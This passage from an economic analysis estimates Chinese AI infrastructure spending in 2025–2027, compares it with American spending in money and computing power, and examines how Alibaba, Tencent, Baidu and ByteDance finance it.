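| Independent data-centre operators | GDS, VNET, RangeIDC, Aofei |

Huawei does not fit the description, and ByteDance is missing from the list even though Rhodium names its upgraded plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026. Most likely, the report uses two different groups of companies. Its analysis of how companies pay for AI required published accounts, which ByteDance does not have. Its forecast used spending plans, described as guidance from "major hyperscalers and telecoms", and Rhodium could add ByteDance's plan from press reports. The 932 billion would then cover ByteDance and all or most of the surveyed companies. The list also omits the other large private developers, DeepSeek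 and Moonshot.

ByteDance's share of the spending is the least certain. Growth of 103% implies a total of about 459 billion yuan for 2025. Alibaba's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company had spent about 120 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters. Tencent spent about 80 billion if its last quarter was like the first three, and ByteDance about 150 billion. By this rough estimate, all the others, including Huawei and the telecom operators, would account for about 110 billion ($16 billion).

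For 2026 the calculation is reversed, using information available to Rhodium when it published in September. The table assumes that Alibaba spends as much in the second half as in the first, that Tencent keeps spending at its June-quarter rate, and that the other companies' spending grows by between zero and 50%.

| Billion yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium's total | 459 | 932 |
| Alibaba | about 120 | about 190 |
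| Tencent | about 80 | about 190 |
| Baidu, Huawei, telecom operators and smaller companies | about 110 (remainder) | 110 to 165 |
| ByteDance | about 150 (press reports) | 390 to 440 (remainder) |

On these assumptions, ByteDance spends $58 billion to $66 billion in 2026, more than 40% of the national total. This is close to the $70 billion it was reportedly discussing and about twice the 200 billion yuan in the earlier report. If it spends only 200 billion yuan, the national total falls to roughly 700 billion yuan ($104 billion), and growth in 2026 falls from 103% to a little over 50%. Tencent's strong September quarter would make up some of the difference.

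The 2027 forecast, which requires about 360 billion yuan of additional spending, depends even more on ByteDance. Tencent expects to stay near its current level, and Wu said in November that Alibaba was moving past its heaviest period of investment. If ByteDance increased its spending to $100 billion, that would supply well over half of the additional amount. Otherwise, the telecom operators, Huawei and the smaller companies would have to increase their spending extremely fast.

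Adding up companies' spending can also count some purchases twice and miss others. When Tencent rents capacity from a Chinese data-centre operator in the survey, the total already includes the operator's purchases, so adding Tencent's prepayments would count the same capacity twice. When Tencent rents from a private Chinese company or a foreign one, the total leaves out the machines. Tencent's prepayments are large enough for this to matter.

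### How much of the spending is for AI

Most of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure goes on data centres, and they now tend to describe nearly all of that as AI. Alibaba's total capex from April 2025 to June 2026 was about 194 billion yuan, and Wu counted 190 billion of it towards the AI and cloud plan. But that 190 billion includes servers that run customers' websites and databases, as well as the extra CPUs for agents. Tencent's capex also includes offices and land. Rhodium must have separated the telecom operators' AI spending from their network spending somehow, and its result depends on how it did so.

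AI chips, a narrower and more easily defined category, made up 85 billion yuan of the 160 billion yuan budget (53%) in ByteDance's first plan for 2026. According to Goldman Sachs, Chinese companies historically spent 50% to 75% of their capital expenditure on foreign chips, but domestic chips are now gaining ground. In the American clusters that Cottier and colleagues studied, AI chips were about half of the hardware cost. At that ratio, a cluster with 85 billion yuan of chips would need about 170 billion yuan of hardware in total, more than ByteDance's whole budget. The plan must therefore have been almost entirely for AI, and chips must have taken a larger share of each cluster's cost than in America, perhaps because Chinese buyers pay more for them.

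If about half of Rhodium's total goes to AI chips, the Chinese companies it covers will spend about $70 billion on them in 2026. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's ratio to all the others.

Rising prices mean that spending has grown faster than the amount of equipment bought. China's imports of integrated circuits and similar parts were worth 58% more in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier, while the volume of integrated circuits rose by only about 8%, according to BOFIT. The average price therefore rose by roughly 46%. Part of that rise may reflect a shift to better chips, and the statistics include parts for phones and cars as well as servers. But if Alibaba's equipment prices had risen by as much, its 75% increase in spending in the June quarter would have bought only about 20% more equipment.

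### How much of it could serve training

The same AI chips can often both train a model and serve it to users (inference). Lau said Tencent's new infrastructure could be used to keep training new generations of models as well as to generate output for users. A company could in principle turn most of its AI chips over to one very large training run, but it would have to take them away from paying customers.

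Baidu's Robin Li said in November that demand for computing used to come mainly from training but that training and inference now matter equally, according to Caixin. He expects inference to drive the long-term growth in demand for AI chips. Baidu sells computing for both training and inference, so Li is well placed to judge, but he has a commercial interest in predicting that inference will grow.

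Usage figures support him. In March 2026 Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, according to an official figure cited by BOFIT. By the autumn a single Tencent product, the office assistant WorkBuddy, was processing more than 100 trillion a day for just over ten million users, according to Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). Tokens are an imperfect measure of computing because a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one, but growth on this scale still requires a lot of machines. Of the uses that Tencent's prepayments for computing are meant to cover, only improvements to its Hy models are clearly training; the others are inference for WorkBuddy, AI in its other products and demand from outside customers.

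Chinese developers have usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference, according to 王. As long as that holds, only spending on foreign chips adds much to training capacity, and ByteDance's decision to spend a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips leaves a smaller share for foreign ones. Alibaba, however, is already training the next version of its Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and expects them to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. If they do, a larger share of Alibaba's spending could serve training even if the total doesn't grow.

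Other companies train models on some of the computing capacity that Alibaba or Baidu rents out. Independent model developers are among the hyperscalers' major customers, according to Rhodium Group, but each tenant gets only part of the rented capacity.

Li's even split gives a rough upper limit for a single company. Half of Tencent's likely 2026 capital expenditure would be about $18 billion. If Tencent could put all of that into one cluster with a four-year life, a four-month training run would use up about $1.5 billion of the cluster's value. The real figure would be lower because some of the money goes to buildings and offices, the equipment arrives over twelve months and at more than one site, and Tencent's researchers need part of the training capacity for experiments.

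## Chinese and American spending compared in money and in computing power

In 2026 the largest American technology companies are spending roughly five to eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the largest Chinese ones, depending on the source. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because Chinese AI chips do less computing for the same money.

### The totals and why they differ

Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to raise their capital expenditure from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's expects the six largest American hyperscalers to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, or 5.6 times as much as the Chinese companies, and close to $1 trillion in 2027.

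The ratio is almost the same in published accounts, which involve no forecasting. In the June quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $107.9 billion, 5.5 times the 131.9 billion yuan ($19.7 billion) spent by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, based on the company figures in Caixin Global. This comparison leaves out Amazon and ByteDance.

Forecasts for America vary partly, and perhaps largely, because forecasters kept raising them. At the end of 2025 they expected the hyperscalers to spend $529 billion in 2026. By early November 2026 they expected $871 billion, or 2.7% of American GDP, according to an article in Caixin by the chief macroeconomist of Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker. Between those dates, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, gave a total of $670 billion in June, and Moody's gave its $785 billion in September.

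Spending totals also depend on which companies are counted. FactSet's count of more than $690 billion covered five hyperscalers, while the Caixin article's discussion of cash flow covers six companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. A count limited to the older cloud companies omits the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which SpaceX owns. Accounting also affects the totals, as including finance leases and prepayments helps raise FactSet's own figure to nearly $800 billion.

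Most of the uncertainty about Chinese spending concerns ByteDance. Moody's total of $140 billion nearly matches Rhodium Group's 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), but both seem to depend on ByteDance spending about $70 billion, the amount it was reportedly discussing, according to a report Moody's cites. If ByteDance spends 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) instead, the national total falls to about $104 billion, and the American companies spend 7.5 to 8.4 times as much.

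The ratio of Chinese to American spending has been more stable than the amounts. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (November 2025) forecast that China's top internet firms would invest more than $70 billion in 2026, which it put at 15% to 20% of American spending. That implies an American total of roughly $350 billion to $470 billion. Chinese and American companies are now on course to spend about twice those amounts, and the Chinese total is still 16% to 18% of the American one. Chinese companies more than doubled their spending in a year, but the ratio did not rise and the gap in dollars widened.

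A national total is also a poor guide to what one company could spend on one cluster. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put Microsoft's 2025 AI capital expenditure at about $80 billion and compared it with Alibaba's three-year plan, which was worth $57 billion at the late-2026 exchange rate. Alibaba has since sped up its spending, but at its current pace it would still take about two years to spend what Microsoft spent in 2025.

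### Leases and announced programmes

Capital expenditure leaves out much of what companies rent. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Moody's report, the six American hyperscalers have about $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments, including more than $820 billion for leases that have not yet started. The $1.2 trillion is more than eight times the leading Chinese companies' expected capital expenditure for 2026, but it covers many years of rent. If the leases last ten years on average, the payments come to about $120 billion a year, which is not far below the Chinese companies' expected spending.

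Tenants often buy their own chips, which do appear in their capital expenditure, so the leases mostly add buildings, cooling and power supply to the American total. For example, a fund managed by the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of Meta's Hyperion campus and helped pay for it by selling about $27.3 billion of bonds privately, according to Caixin. Meta owns the other 20%, rents the campus, and keeps the joint venture off its balance sheet. The bonds equal a fifth of a year's Chinese capital expenditure.

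Chinese companies also rent data centres, so leases affect both sides of the comparison. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity delivered in China and rents nearly all of what it occupies, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Two publicly listed data-centre landlords, GDS and VNET, signed large orders totalling 1.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. The value of ByteDance's leases is not public.

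Announced programmes are even harder to compare with annual spending. Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, has a stated size of up to $500 billion over four years. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, nearly as much as Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend in 2026. But the $500 billion was an ambition, and the partners did not have the money when they announced it. OpenAI still needs outside support for individual sites, such as Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio data centre. Nvidia may never have to honour that guarantee, but its maximum equals three quarters of the Chinese companies' expected spending for 2026.

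Adding Stargate to the American total would count some of the money twice. Oracle, a Stargate partner, is also one of the hyperscalers in the wider counts, so those counts already include its share of the construction.

China has its own announced programme, which Udinmwen (2026) described in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* as a $295 billion plan (about 2 trillion yuan) for a national network of data centres running mostly on Chinese chips. That is about 60% of Stargate's stated size. Like Stargate's figure, it is a poor guide to spending in any particular year, and some of the money may overlap with what the telecom operators and cloud companies already intend to invest.

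### The price of computing on Huawei and Nvidia chips

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. The usual method divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Eight-bit numbers are precise enough for much of the arithmetic in training. The measure leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, all of which affect how much work a cluster does.

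Nvidia's B300 has about the performance of 2.5 H100s and costs roughly $40,000, or $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has about half the performance of an H100. It has no authoritative price, but at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, an H100-equivalent costs $40,000, 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's. For calculations with 4-bit numbers, which suit running finished models better than training them, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's computing is 3.4 times as expensive.

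These ratios depend heavily on the assumed price. Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for $8,000 to match the B300 in 8-bit computing power per dollar.

The B300 and Huawei's 950DT are equally good value for work limited by memory speed. Generating text is often such work, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. The B300 reads 8 terabytes a second, while the 950DT reads 4 and sells for half the price. A Chinese company that buys Huawei chips to serve users may therefore get nearly as much for its money as an American one, but a company that buys them for training, which needs more arithmetic, gets much less.

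Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger than the specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. Huawei partly makes up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack, which helps when a training run has to spread over many chips.

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, also does less 8-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has 0.76 times the performance of an H100. A teardown found that it contained processor parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and chose smaller pieces of silicon, probably because large ones are faulty too often. Giving up foreign parts seems to have reduced the chip's arithmetic performance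 by about a third, although the 950DT reads memory about 25% faster than the 910C. Huawei plans to double performance in each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip in 4-bit arithmetic to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Higher memory prices raise the cost of servers everywhere and were one reason ByteDance increased its budget. Huawei's greater difficulty is obtaining high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that leading AI chips use, at any price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Huawei has responded by making half of this year's chips with slower memory, in a version designed for the stage of serving a model where memory speed matters least.

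### Cheap buildings and cheap power

Land, labour and construction cost less in China, and Moody's finds that data-centre buildings and cooling systems are significantly cheaper per megawatt of capacity. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Chinese builders routinely deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in under twelve months. This speed also saves money, because chips lose value while they sit unused before a building is ready.

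Huawei's systems offset much of this advantage because they need more power for the same computing. The CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's GB200 rack draws 145. After allowing for the CloudMatrix's greater computing power, Tom's Hardware calculates that it uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same computing. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses a factor of 2.5 from a SemiAnalysis comparison. If a Chinese data centre cost half as much per megawatt as an American one, but its chips needed 2.4 times the power for the same work, the building would cost 20% more per unit of computing.

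The same happens with electricity. Chinese prices fell to $56 per megawatt-hour in some regions in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. If an American operator pays $80, the ceiling Goujon and colleagues used to estimate available supply, a Chinese operator with Huawei chips still pays about 60% more for electricity per unit of computing. But energy was only 9% of the cost of a training run in the American data of Cottier and colleagues, so a 60% higher electricity bill would add about 5% to the total.

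The table combines the capital costs, in dollars per H100-equivalent. It assumes that AI chips make up half the cost of hardware and buildings a third of the total American cost, in line with the shares given earlier. It also assumes that Chinese buildings cost half as much per megawatt and that Huawei chips need 2.4 times the power.

| | Nvidia B300 in America | Huawei 950DT in China |
|---|---|---|
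| AI chips | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Rest of the servers and the network | $16,000 | $16,000 to $40,000 |
| Buildings and power systems | $16,000 | $19,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $75,000 to $99,000 |

The range in the second row reflects uncertainty about how much extra equipment Huawei's chips need, since matching one B300 takes five 950DTs, along with their servers and cables. On these assumptions, a dollar spent on a Huawei cluster in China buys half to two thirds as much computing as a dollar spent on an Nvidia cluster in America. Without China's lower building costs, the Chinese total would be about $19,000 higher.

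The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* is more favourable to Huawei and suggests that the full cost of the two kinds of system "might not be all that different". For the totals in the table to match, Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for about $6,500 to $7,000, a third of the assumed price. A manufacturer might accept a low price under political pressure to supply the home market, but it has little reason to if it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

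### The foreign chips that China still uses

Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, and Nvidia's H200 became easier for them to buy in 2026. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It therefore counts as one H100-equivalent, and an H200 priced below $40,000 is better value for training than Huawei's 950DT.

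Other Nvidia chips arrive illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) state in *No Red Flags*, another SemiAnalysis article, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If all of them were in racks like the GB200's, which use about 2 kilowatts per chip, there would be around 750,000 chips, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Older chips do less computing per watt, so the true total in H100-equivalents is probably lower. Even half of 1.9 million would exceed the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

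Smuggled chips are unlikely to be cheap. A black-market rack of B300s cost $2.8 million in November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The price had been rising sharply, but it can't be converted to a price per chip because racks hold different numbers of chips. A Chinese buyer who pays well above $40,000 for a B300 loses some or all of the B300's advantage over Huawei's chip.

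Chinese companies also use foreign chips that never enter the country. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before the remote-access rule took effect. Nvidia was also tightening supply itself. Downing reports that its cloud partners must now get 51% of their business from outside China.

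Chinese capital expenditure does not include any of this rented computing. By this estimate, China's developers can use more computing from foreign clouds than Huawei will manufacture in all of 2026. A comparison based only on capital expenditure therefore understates the computing available to China while the rentals last.

### Why gigawatts mislead

Measured in electrical capacity, China looks much closer to America. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put American data-centre capacity at 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and China's at 28, according to Crowdfund Insider. It expects America to have 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030. On this forecast, China's capacity grows faster in percentage terms, but the gap widens from 24 gigawatts to 33.

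SemiAnalysis finds a larger gap than the IEA does. Its figure for China is lower, despite being more recent, and its figure for America is higher. It tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building and counts just over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in America at the end of 2026. Goldman Sachs expected China to have 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15, so these three are relatively close.

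America has 1.9 times China's data-center capacity by the IEA's count and 2.3 times by SemiAnalysis's, but its companies are spending more than five times as much. Much of the difference comes from the equipment inside the data centers. The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. If China filled all 24 of its gigawatts with Huawei's 910C systems, they would do as much computing as about 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's GB200s, based on Rhodium's factor of 2.5 for computing per gigawatt. If America's 56 gigawatts held only GB200s, its advantage would rise from 2.3 times in power to nearly 6 times in computing.

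Many data centres in both countries hold ordinary servers for websites, banks and phone networks rather than AI chips, which probably distorts the Chinese total more than the American one. Everlyn and colleagues describe a Chinese industry that grew by renting small amounts of space to many customers, while American operators were already building campuses of several hundred megawatts for a few very large tenants. State telecom companies still own a third of Chinese capacity. This history left China with both many empty data centres and a shortage of AI capacity, because a half-empty hall designed for office servers can't easily take racks that draw ten times as much power.

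Gigawatts are more useful for judging whether electricity will hold China back. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, largely from coal plants that now run less than half the time. Because Chinese chips are less efficient, these would match about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, slightly more than the IEA expects America to have in total. The IEA forecasts that China will have 67 gigawatts, less than a quarter of what its power system could support, so Chinese companies will run out of chips or money long before electricity.

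### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Cottier and Bye worked this out largely from satellite pictures. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that derived how much power the computers inside could draw. The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers and probably can't hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with room for up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three were already running, judging by blurred fan blades, visible vapour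 and similar signs, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

The estimate of the number of chips combines the power available with Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened. It comes to about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate. If that site's own figure is right, the interval implies a ratio between 8 and 31.

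Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. This figure is inside the range in the table above, but it is poor evidence for that range. Epoch AI's database gives a cost of about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch AI almost certainly multiplied the site's power by a standard price. Huawei may have paid much less for its buildings, and it makes its own chips, so it does not pay another company's profit margin on them.

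If the $6.4 billion is roughly right, a four-month training run using the entire campus would use up at most $530 million of its value, assuming a four-year life, and nearer $400 million if a third of the cost went into long-lasting buildings. One of China's largest AI sites is therefore too small for a billion-dollar run of normal length. The site is also growing slowly. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents and a fifth, due in early 2028, to bring it to 141,000. The fifth building will hold Ascend 950s and increase the site's power by more than half but its computing by only about a third, because the newer chips do less 8-bit arithmetic.

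The ratio of 14 compares the two countries' large sites and doesn't measure the national gap. Two other Chinese campuses, VNET's at Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found nothing much bigger in a broad search. Horinger had used only 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. China's computing power is spread over many medium-sized sites, so its disadvantage is greater for a very large training run than for everyday use.

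### How the computing gap compares with the spending gap

America's estimated lead over China is larger in total computing power than in spending. Moody's forecasts imply a spending ratio of 5.6 to 1. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that America has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates about nine times.

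Part of the difference comes from timing. A country's computing capacity accumulates over several years of purchases, and Chinese companies spent very little before 2025. UBS estimated that the leading ones spent a tenth as much as their American peers in 2025. If China's share of spending had been at its current level since 2023, the gap in computing would be smaller today, even with the same chips.

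The price of computing probably explains the rest. If all Chinese capital expenditure in 2026 went into Huawei clusters at the prices in the table, a US-to-China spending ratio of 5.6 would become a computing ratio of 9 to 12 for the new equipment. H200s and smuggled chips at moderate prices lower that ratio, and renting foreign computing adds to China's computing power without capital expenditure. The spending gap therefore understates the computing gap, though by less than a comparison of the two countries' chips alone would imply.

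Comparisons of chip production show a far wider gap. Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith of the Hudson Institute, estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s while America makes 6.9 million, a ratio of at least 43. These figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent, and chips from Huawei's domestic rivals. They are a better guide to where China would stand if it lost all its foreign supply.

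For a Chinese company planning a training cluster, the price of computing matters more than any ratio between Chinese and American totals. A billion-dollar, four-month training run in America requires $12 billion of Nvidia hardware. Matching that hardware with Huawei's 950DT would cost $21 billion to $30 billion, assuming Epoch AI's price for the chip and the same share of peak performance. The company would need to raise roughly twice as much capital to train the same model in the same time.

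## Whether the large companies can keep paying

In the first half of 2026, China's three main listed hyperscalers, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, together stopped generating enough cash from their businesses to cover their investment. Their combined free cash flow fell from 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan (minus $2.4 billion), according to Rhodium Group. To keep spending, they have to use savings, borrow, sell shares, or find landlords and leasing firms to buy some of the assets for them.

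### Cash from shopping, games and advertising

The shortfall grew quickly after June. Alibaba's free cash flow for the September quarter was minus 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion), as 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and Tencent's was minus 69.1 billion. Together they were short by about 104 billion yuan ($15.5 billion) in three months, more than six times the shortfall of all three companies in the previous half-year. Alibaba's shortfall was smaller than in the June quarter, but Tencent's was five times as large, mainly because of its prepayments for computing.

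The older businesses that pay for AI depend heavily on spending by Chinese households. In 2025 the big cloud companies earned 57% of their revenue from e-commerce, entertainment and advertising linked to domestic consumption, according to 虎嗅网's summary of the full Rhodium report. Adjusted profit at Alibaba's e-commerce group fell 44% in the financial year to March 2026, mostly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

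That profit has since recovered, more than tripling from a year earlier to 38.9 billion yuan ($5.8 billion) in the September quarter, even though Alibaba's revenue from Chinese e-commerce fell by 5%. The advertising and service fees it collects from merchants fell by 5% too, but rose by 1% after adjusting for incentives paid to merchants. 饶 reports that Alibaba credited the higher profit mainly to better results in fast delivery and greater efficiency. Such improvements can restore lost profit, but they can't keep raising it for years unless sales also grow.

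Competition also moves cash among the companies that invest in AI. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, is one of the rivals taking business from Alibaba, so some of the money Alibaba loses goes to another buyer of AI chips. A price war is worse for AI investment as a whole because the money goes to customers as discounts.

Tencent's older businesses are doing better. In the September quarter, its domestic games revenue rose by 11% and its advertising revenue by 19%. Tencent says its adjusted operating profit would have grown by 8% to 83.3 billion yuan ($12.4 billion) without its new AI products, but it fell by 6% to 68.1 billion yuan with them included. The AI products reduced profit by 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) that quarter, up from 10.5 billion yuan the previous quarter.

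Baidu has the least room to keep spending. Its capital expenditure in the June quarter was 11.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion), while its net profit was about 2.3 billion yuan, according to NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* (2026).

In its results for the March quarter, Tencent still described its core businesses as "providing the cash flow to fund our AI investments". By November, TMTPost described the funding as a mixture of core profit and new borrowing. Tencent had 102.4 billion yuan ($15.3 billion) more cash than debt at the end of September 2025 (Tencent, 2025). A year later, it had 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash.

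### Tencent's prepayments

NextFin News and Tencent classify the company's prepayments for computing differently. NextFin News put Tencent's capex payments for the June quarter at 59.3 billion yuan and described 51.4 billion of this as prepayments. Tencent's own results include the prepayments in operating cash flow and list capex payments separately.

The prepayments in the September quarter were larger than the capex payments, which confirms that NextFin News was wrong to count them as part of capex.

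The mistake leaves out almost half of what Tencent paid. Capex and prepayments together came to 111 billion yuan ($16.5 billion) in the June quarter and 151 billion ($22.6 billion) in the September quarter. Some of the computing is probably for later years, because the long-term part of the balance-sheet item that includes prepayments rose from 24.5 billion yuan in December 2025 to 91.2 billion in June 2026. The item also covers deposits and other assets, but nothing else in Tencent's account of the half-year explains an increase of that size.

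A prepayment reduces Tencent's cash now and its profit later, when it uses the computing. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told analysts that these outflows would decline because the company had secured long-term contracts, and that they might even reverse in some quarters, according to Yicai Global.

If he is right, Tencent's finances are stronger than its free cash flow suggests. Before prepayments, its operations brought in about 104 billion yuan in the June quarter and 89 billion in the September quarter. The September amount covered capex, media content and leases, with 17 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) left over. Four such quarters would leave 68 billion yuan, of which the annual dividend would take 41.6 billion. Tencent could keep buying equipment at its current rate without much borrowing if its older businesses keep bringing in as much cash and it doesn't need another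 round of prepayments.

### AI revenue against AI spending

Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion. Annual recurring revenue is usually a company's latest monthly income from subscriptions and regular usage, multiplied by twelve. ByteDance accounts for about $4 billion, Alibaba for $2.4 billion, and independent model developers for most of the rest. Rhodium's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are $40 billion and $65 billion.

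AI revenue falls far short of infrastructure spending in both countries. The Chinese total equals 7.7% of the $139 billion that Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The two American developers' revenue equals about 13% of the roughly $800 billion that it expects American companies to spend. American AI revenue is about ten times Chinese revenue, but as a share of spending it is less than twice as high.

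However, recurring revenue from models leaves out most of what cloud companies earn by renting out computing. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) in the September quarter, or about $10.7 billion at an annual rate, which equals Rhodium's figure for the whole country's models. Some of that revenue comes from AI developers that rent Alibaba's machines with their investors' money, so it lasts only as long as they can raise more.

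AI also helps sell advertising. Tencent's advertising revenue in the June quarter rose 7.8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) from a year earlier, and the company credited AI with part of the increase. The entire increase would have covered only 7% of what Tencent paid for equipment and computing that quarter.

If the equipment and buildings bought for $139 billion last five years on average, they lose about $28 billion of value a year. The Chinese investment bank CICC, in *中金：AI的金融时刻* (2026), assumes that a mature AI business keeps about half its revenue after running costs. At that margin, China would need roughly $56 billion of AI revenue a year to cover the lost value, before any return to investors. This is five times the models' current revenue, and it would cover only one year's purchases.

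Low prices are one reason revenue is so far behind. Leading Chinese models mostly cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, according to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that 虎嗅网 cites, while Anthropic's best models cost $2 to $4. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, compared with the estimated 1 billion yuan a day that Douyin earns from advertising.

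Most Chinese developers and cloud companies have raised their prices since the start of 2026. Around May, ByteDance tested Doubao subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan ($10 to $75), and many users asked whether the free version would get worse.

Alibaba's AI cloud business is already profitable, with an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) on revenue of 61 billion in the September quarter. Its margin was 14%, up from 9% in 2025 but below the 39% and 34% at Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's models and apps, which it reports separately, lost 10.5 billion yuan, more than the cloud profit, on revenue of 4.4 billion.

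Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years and the company's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. According to 饶's account of the November call, Wu also expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, which conflicts with the report that Alibaba was already moving past peak investment. If 饶's account is right, Alibaba will need outside money or its own savings for almost two more years.

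### Why loans are cheap and bonds are rare

ByteDance has arranged the largest known loan. In June 2026 it was discussing about $20 billion with banks, and by early September it had lined up $29.6 billion, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. The loan is syndicated, or shared, among about 30 banks. ByteDance's previous offshore loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion.

The new loan runs for three years and can be extended to five. The initial interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars, compared with 0.85 points on ByteDance's earlier offshore borrowing. 丁 describes the rate as among the lowest for such loans to Chinese technology companies. The money is for general corporate purposes, so ByteDance doesn't have to spend it on AI. On 4 September the banks were still confirming their shares and had not signed, according to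 TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026).

Banks offered ByteDance a little over $30 billion before the deadline, far more than it had originally asked for. ByteDance then took nearly all of it, so there is no sign that banks would have lent much more at that interest rate. It also borrowed at a good time, because Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years and banks were short of good borrowers.

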